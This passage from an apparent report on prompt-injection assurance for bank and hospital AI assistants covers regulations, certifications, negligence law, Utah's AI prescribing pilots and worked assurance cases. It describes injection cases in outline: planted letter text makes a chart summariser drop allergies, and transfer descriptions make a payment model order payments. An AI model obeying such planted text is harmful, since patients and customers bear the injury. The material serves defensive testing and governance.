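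NHS England has more specific rules for scribes. Its April 2025 guidance says that a scribe which uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device and needs at least Class I registration. That is a low bar, because makers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance. Two clinical safety standards with legal force are stricter: DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the hospital or practice. Under these standards, the maker and the hospital or practice must each keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining clinical risk is acceptable. Both logs should include the risk that a planted letter causes the scribe to leave an allergy out of a summary.

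The NHS's standard assessment of digital products has also asked suppliers for a recent outside penetration test that covers the OWASP Top 10, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of risks for ordinary web applications. A scribe could pass such a test without anyone trying a prompt injection, so the buyer should also ask for a test against OWASP's separate list for language models.

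### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will eventually require makers of "high-risk" systems to provide evidence of security. Under Article 15, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which on any natural reading include injected instructions.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on the Act's own list and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

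Even then, the duties would not cover most of the assistants discussed here. The list of high-risk uses includes software that judges whether a person is creditworthy and software that sorts emergency patients, but not software that makes payments. A medical device counts as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment before sale, so many scribes would not count either. Because the Act classifies systems by their purpose, a bank's assistant can have broad access without being "high-risk", and a vendor's statement that its product isn't high-risk is no evidence of how well it resists prompt injection.

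| Document | Does it bind? | Main evidence | Closest it comes to rare injection failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | No | Validation of non-generative models | May cover an injection filter |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | No | Whatever suits the consequences | Monitoring of low-frequency events |
| Treasury framework | No | Control objectives | General security controls |
| DORA | Yes | Yearly tests, and threat-led tests for selected banks | Testers may choose injection as a way in |
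| Britain's SS1/23 | Supervisors expect banks to follow it | Independent validation | General testing of models |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Not directly | Testing matched to a risk rating | Includes agents |
| FDA device rules | The statute does | Threat model and penetration test | Judges exploitability instead of past frequency |
| Joint Commission guidance | No | Local testing and monitoring | Confidential reports of safety events |
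| NHS clinical safety standards | Yes | Hazard log and safety case | Covers any hazard the authors identify |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties start | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Inputs designed to cause errors |

### Certificates for a process and tests of a product

Vendors often answer questions about prompt injection by sending a certificate. Its value depends on whether the auditor examined how the company manages AI or attacked the product the customer will use.

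Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. A company must assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and effects on people, set controls and audit itself. An outside auditor checks that it does so, normally on a three-year cycle with yearly visits. The auditor doesn't need to attempt any injections, so a certified company's assistant could still obey planted instructions. The certificate gives a buyer some reason to think that somebody is responsible for retesting after a change. It covers only the activities in its scope, so a vendor might have certified its research department but not the scribe.

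HITRUST, an American organisation whose certificates are common among healthcare suppliers, assesses the product more directly. Since late 2024 it has offered an AI security certification that adds up to 44 requirements to its ordinary security assessment. An outside assessor checks whether the controls exist and operate in a particular deployed system, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work. This can confirm that a filter is running and that the assistant's permissions are restricted, but it gives less information about whether a determined attacker could get round these controls.

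AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, combines an audit of the vendor with test attacks on its agent. A certificate lasts a year, but outside testers must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, which suits a product that changes often. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to want realistic tests, since an insurer pays for failures that the tests miss. But it also earns money when vendors seek certification. A buyer can settle some of the doubt about the tests by asking for the test report, because the certificate doesn't state how many attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded.

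Other standards tell developers what to do without certifying anyone. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on a British government code of practice. The threats it covers include indirect prompt injection, and its 13 principles apply from a system's design to the end of its life. Developers must test a system before release, the organisation that operates it must test it before deployment, and both should use independent testers with relevant skills. The operator's duty to test matters most to a hospital or bank, because it means they cannot rely entirely on the developer's results. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding by including it in a contract.

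OWASP's lists are the simplest of these documents. Prompt injection comes first in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, which also includes "excessive agency", where an application has more permissions or autonomy than it needs. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with the hijacking of an agent's goal. The lists work well for checking that a test plan covers the obvious risks. A vendor's claim to be "OWASP compliant" means little, because OWASP doesn't certify products against the lists and they don't define a pass mark.

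NIST's work is the most detailed but the least finished. Its 2024 profile for generative AI describes direct and indirect injection. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which adapt the federal government's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, with separate overlays for a single agent and for several agents working together. An overlay could specify, for instance, how an existing control on access rights should apply to a bank's agent that acts for many customers. A draft profile from December 2025 links AI to NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework. Watson reports two further projects from 2026. One is a profile for critical infrastructure. The other is a draft framework for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems, on which NIST took comments until 6 October. This draft framework comes closest to addressing what counts as adequate evidence.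 All of these documents are voluntary for private companies, but American regulators and auditors often borrow NIST's terms, so the documents are likely to shape what examiners ask.

| Standard | Examines the management process | Checks controls in the product | Attacks the product | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Only as examples of the process | No | Yes |
| HITRUST AI security | Partly | Yes | Not its main method | Yes |
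| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least quarterly | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes | Calls for security testing | None from ETSI itself |
| OWASP lists | No | Serve as a checklist | Suggest attacks to try | No |
| NIST profiles and overlays | Yes | Yes | Recommend testing | No |

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI scribe that reads imported letters, and the vendor sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a HITRUST certificate and a penetration test report from last March. The hospital should first check that both certificates name the scribe, not only the company or its data centre. It should then compare the version tested with the version on offer. If the vendor has since replaced the language model, the report describes a different product. The hospital should also find out whether the testers planted text in a referral letter, how many different texts they tried and what they counted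 as a failure. If they attacked only the login page, the report is good evidence about login security but not about planted text, and the hospital will have to commission a test using letters or restrict what the scribe can reach.

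## Deciding how much assurance is enough

No regulator appears to have set a pass mark for prompt injection, so each bank or hospital has to choose its own. It can set a maximum failure rate, take every reasonably practicable precaution, demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm, or refuse some uses. All four approaches come from fields that have better data and mostly don't face attackers.

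### A maximum failure rate

American and European aviation regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. The industrial standard IEC 61508 sets similar limits for equipment such as the automatic shutdown system of a chemical plant. At the second of its four levels, the system may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

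A numerical limit is easy to audit, but it relies on a fairly stable failure rate. Suppose a bank allows one successful injection in 100,000 attempts. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes to support a claim that it meets this limit. The claim would no longer hold once a criminal found a text that works.

Even aviation regulators don't apply the one-in-a-billion figure directly to software. They accept software developed under DO-178C, a standard that requires more rigorous specification, review and testing for software whose failure would have more serious consequences.

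Numerical limits work better for things the institution controls, such as the amount an assistant can pay in a day or the number of patient charts it can open in a session. An attacker can't change these limits by rewording a message.

### Every reasonably practicable precaution

British law requires employers to reduce risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which followed a miner's death in a tunnel collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

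This test works well when data are scarce. A bank can see that a saved-payee rule is cheap and prevents a large loss without knowing how often criminals will attack. It still needs to estimate how often they will attack when it considers more expensive precautions. The bank also has to repeat the test, because a new attack or a cheaper defence changes which precautions are worth taking.

However, the institution judges its own costs and may call a precaution impracticable when it is only inconvenient, so someone independent should review the precautions it rejected. A dangerous system can also pass the test if a large risk remains after every practicable precaution has been taken. Britain's Health and Safety Executive deals with this by treating some risks as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances.

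### Tiers and refusals

The OCC links the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of a failure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises trials of AI prescribing, similarly says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

Tiers based on consequences work well against an adaptive attacker because engineers can check an application's reach without predicting what the attacker will write. They fail if that reach grows unnoticed after approval, or if the approver considers only one session when the same injected text could affect thousands of customers. Each tier also needs specific requirements to have any effect.

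An institution needs no data on attacks to refuse a deployment. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends refusal when an institution can't tolerate the residual risk, and Utah has excluded controlled drugs and emergency care from its prescribing trials. But refusal has drawbacks. In a proposal included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a company says that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. If a hospital refuses a chart assistant, some of its staff may paste records into a public chatbot instead.

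An approver can combine the four approaches. It makes sense to start by refusing any use whose design can't rule out an intolerable outcome, and then to sort the remaining uses into tiers. Within each tier, the institution takes every reasonably practicable precaution and uses numerical limits for payments, access and tests.

### What a court may ask afterwards

If an attack succeeds anyway, a court may have to decide whether the institution was negligent, meaning that it caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. An American bank must refund unauthorised consumer transfers whether or not it was negligent, but negligence matters when a patient is injured or a customer sues over a false warning in the bank's app.

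Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Second Circuit, 1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat if someone had been on board to notice the leak.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

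B < P × L.

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and must bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Suppose a control costs a bank $400,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected loss falls from $1,000,000 to $250,000:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $50,000,000 = $750,000 saved.

The control saves almost twice what it costs, so a bank that omitted it would look careless. This result depends heavily on how well the control works against real attackers. If they adapt and the control only lowers the chance to 1.5 percent, it saves $250,000, which is less than it costs, and omitting it would no longer be careless under the formula. To break even, the control must lower the chance by 0.8 percentage points.

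The loss in the formula includes other people's losses as well as the bank's. If customers, vendors and insurers would bear 70 percent of the $50 million, the control saves the bank only $225,000 a year. A bank that considered only its own losses would reject the control, and a court that counted everyone's losses could find that decision negligent.

### Why following the industry may not be enough

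The bank might argue that its competitors don't use the control either. Hand had already dealt with that argument in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost coal barges in a storm in 1928. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard the weather warnings and could have taken shelter. According to the extract from the opinion in Whitney's *Economics 319*, only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, although a reliable set cost little.

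The Second Circuit still held the tugs' owner liable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable but said that a whole industry may lag behind. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Restricting an assistant to the logged-in customer's account is a good candidate for such a precaution because it is cheap, available and effective. An expensive, experimental defence that halves the number of tasks an assistant can complete is a much weaker candidate. Industry practice still counts as evidence, and an institution that does less than its competitors will find it harder to defend its choices. Many American states judge doctors largely by the customary practice of their profession, so *The T. J. Hooper* is more relevant to a hospital's choice of software than to a doctor's diagnosis.

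### Objections to pricing patient harm

To use Hand's formula, a hospital would have to put a price on a death or on the exposure of a psychiatric history. One objection is that any such price is arbitrary. With prompt injection, the hospital would also have to guess the probability. Hand offered the algebra only as "possibly" helpful. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that the burden of the precaution was the only one of the three factors that anyone could ever estimate numerically, and often not even that.

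The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. The hospital saves the cost of the control, while a patient who had no say in the decision suffers the injury. If the hospital prices injuries by what courts award, it will put a lower price on harm to a retired cleaner than on the same harm to a young lawyer, because compensation often includes lost earnings.

Those who defend putting a price on patient harm usually argue that a hospital with a limited budget already does so whenever it declines a precaution, and that others can challenge the price if it is explicit. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but the hospital shouldn't treat the result as permission to omit a control. The British test is better for patient harm, because it requires a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A $1 million control that prevents $750,000 in expected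 harm fails Hand's formula because it costs more than it saves, but the cost is not grossly disproportionate, so the hospital should buy it.

### Three proposed tiers

The tiers below combine the design controls, test methods and legal standards discussed so far. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and the numbers of texts are judgements. The worst thing a hijacked application could do determines its tier.

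| | Tier 1: drafting with no private data | Tier 2: reading one person's data | Tier 3: moving money or reaching many records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Drafting a job advertisement | Summarising the open chart | Paying bills |
| Design limits | No tools and no automatic links or images; a person edits the draft | Server fixes whose data it can read; read-only; no outgoing channel; code copies critical facts such as allergies | Ordinary software limits payees, amounts and records, and a person approves actions on a separate screen |
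| Tests | Known attacks on every release | Also 300 different texts for each serious outcome, from testers who adapt | Also 1,000 different texts for each serious outcome, attacks on the controls themselves and a code review |
| Monitoring | Complaints and occasional samples | Full logs, and alerts when the same text reaches many people | Also alerts on unusual actions, with someone on duty at all hours who can switch it off |
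| Independence | A colleague outside the project approves it | Testers who didn't build it; a separate risk team approves it | Outside testers, and an approver who doesn't report to the product's owner |

If none of 300 attack texts succeeds in testing, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 texts, the bound falls to 0.3 percent. An attacker who can send 50,000 messages could still succeed at either rate, so the tests mainly expose bad designs, and limits built into the system have to contain the harm.

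An application belongs in the highest tier that any of its functions reaches. A drafting tool moves from tier 1 to tier 2 when someone connects it to a customer's account. A clinical application belongs in at least tier 2 even if it reads no records, because a wrong dose can injure a patient without exposing any data.

### Staged release in Utah

An institution can also limit harm by releasing an application gradually. Utah is trying this with AI prescribing, under temporary agreements that relax particular state rules for particular companies. One company, Nolla Health, may prescribe creams and gels to adults whose acne isn't severe. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

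| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires the system to have missed none of its "hard stops", the rules that block patients such as pregnant women. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every prescription.

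Banks could also advance on evidence instead of by a fixed date, and go back automatically after a failure. But the stages measure how the system treats ordinary patients. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the rate for similar patients is probably below 0.6 percent. That result gives no information about prompt injection if none of the 500 tried an attack. An attacker can also wait for the third stage, when a bad prescription that triggers no escalation or reported side effect has a 90 percent chance of escaping review.

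Nolla's best protection against injection is its short list of treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can select only preapproved ones. If ordinary software enforces that list, a hijacked model might choose the wrong acne cream but can't prescribe an opioid.

An earlier pilot carries more risk. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including blood thinners. Under its original agreement, physicians would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then review 5 to 10 percent a month. The state later required 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group could move to the next stage of review. This was sensible because 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets provide little evidence of how well the AI renews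 blood thinners.

Doctronic's early results show why an institution must define success before it runs a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's own physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals its AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share of all renewals that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97 percent. Doctronic's agreement includes the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Under a 95 percent threshold like Nolla's, 91 percent would fail and 97 percent would pass.

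The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". The office replied that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent controlled drugs from being dispensed. The hard stops are the better answer, because the claim about typical users doesn't cover attackers.

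Experts disagree about the Doctronic pilot. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, finds its safeguards meaningful, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach flawed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state has since set up a working group with the board. An independent reviewer who learns of a system after launch is too late to do much of what the upper tiers require.

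Utah leaves responsibility with the companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability in its user terms for medical harm from the AI's output. American banks, by contrast, have declined responsibility for customers' agents.

Before each stage of a staged release, testers should also attack the system with prompt injections, with human review already reduced to the level planned for that stage. The number of users should stay small enough that the institution could bear the loss if a single injected text worked on all of them.

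### Building and attacking an assurance case

An assurance case collects the reasons for an approval in a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Its authors can build one in four steps:

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false, naming the version, the users and the outcomes it covers.
2. Divide it into smaller claims, usually one for each serious outcome.
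3. Attach evidence to each, and explain why the evidence supports it.
4. List the assumptions, and the changes that would end the approval.

Someone else then tries to find flaws in the argument. They can look for a counterexample, such as an attack that works. They can question the evidence, perhaps because the testers never tried uploaded files. Or they can accept the evidence and show that the claim doesn't follow from it, as when a hospital offers a login test as proof that referral letters are harmless.

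If nobody seriously challenges an assurance case, it can become a justification for a decision already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that they missed the dangers the exercise should have revealed.

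### A case for the bank's payment assistant

The bank's rebuilt assistant can pay saved payees up to €200 a day, which puts it in tier 3. The existing test of version 4.2 isn't enough, because it used 300 texts and covered only payments to strangers.

A challenger also finds that two planted transfer descriptions each made the payment-ordering model order a payment, although that model is designed never to read transfer descriptions. The payment service refused both orders, but that doesn't explain how the text reached the model. Suppose the developers discover that a customer's follow-up question carried earlier descriptions into the model's input. They fix this in version 4.3. Outside testers then start again with 1,000 different texts for each of the first three claims below, and none works.

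The main claim is that text written by outsiders can't make version 4.3 pay a stranger, reveal one customer's data to another or show a false warning as if it came from the bank, and that the bank can quickly stop an attack it didn't foresee.

| Claim | Main evidence | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| It can't pay a stranger | The payment service accepts only saved payees, and a code review found no way round this | A thief may persuade the customer to save a new payee |
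| It can't show another customer's data | The server takes the account from the login | The logs contain many customers' data |
| It can't put an attacker's words in the bank's voice | Ordinary code writes every answer from fixed categories | Customers may overlook the label on the sender's words |
| The bank can stop an attack quickly | In an unannounced night drill, the analyst switched the assistant off in 12 minutes | One drill is little evidence |

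The bank responds by holding the first payment to any new payee for a day while it warns the customer through another channel. It also restricts access to the logs, tests the label on real customers and schedules a drill every quarter.

The decision is to deploy the assistant, starting with 5,000 customers. File uploads stay disabled because nobody has tested them. Even if every customer approved a bad payment, the assistant could send at most €1 million a day, all of it to payees that customers had saved. The approval covers only version 4.3.

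### A case for the hospital's chart assistant

The hospital's rebuilt assistant, which summarises one patient's chart and referral letters, belongs in tier 2. Its developers claim clinicians who use the summaries will prescribe as safely as those who read the letters.

Testers plant 300 different texts in letters. None exposes another patient's chart, but nine (3 percent, with an upper limit of about 5 percent) make the summary omit an allergy or change the specialist's advice. The developers reply that code copies the hospital's own allergy list to the top of the screen, and that clinicians have instructions to read the letter before prescribing.

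The challenger accepts the first point but asks for evidence that clinicians follow the instructions. In a simulation, 40 clinicians receive a summary that omits a penicillin allergy recorded only in the letter, and 12 prescribe penicillin without opening the letter. In a comparison group of 40 who have only the letter, two prescribe penicillin.

The claim therefore fails. For patients like the one in the simulation, a planted text that works 3 percent of the time would lead to a dangerous prescription about 0.9 percent of the time (0.03 × 0.30). If the attacker reused a text already known to work 60 percent of the time, the figure would be 18 percent.

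The hospital decides to restrict how the summaries are used. Clinicians may use them to sort letters and prepare for appointments, but not to prescribe. Before the prescribing system accepts a new prescription, it will show the original letter and highlight every mention of an allergy, using a simple word search without a language model. Clinicians might still click past the letter, so the hospital will repeat the simulation before it considers lifting the restriction.

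Some departments also want the older version, which reads letters and can search all 400,000 charts. The hospital refuses it because a single letter containing a successful prompt injection could expose every patient's chart, and testing can't rule that out.
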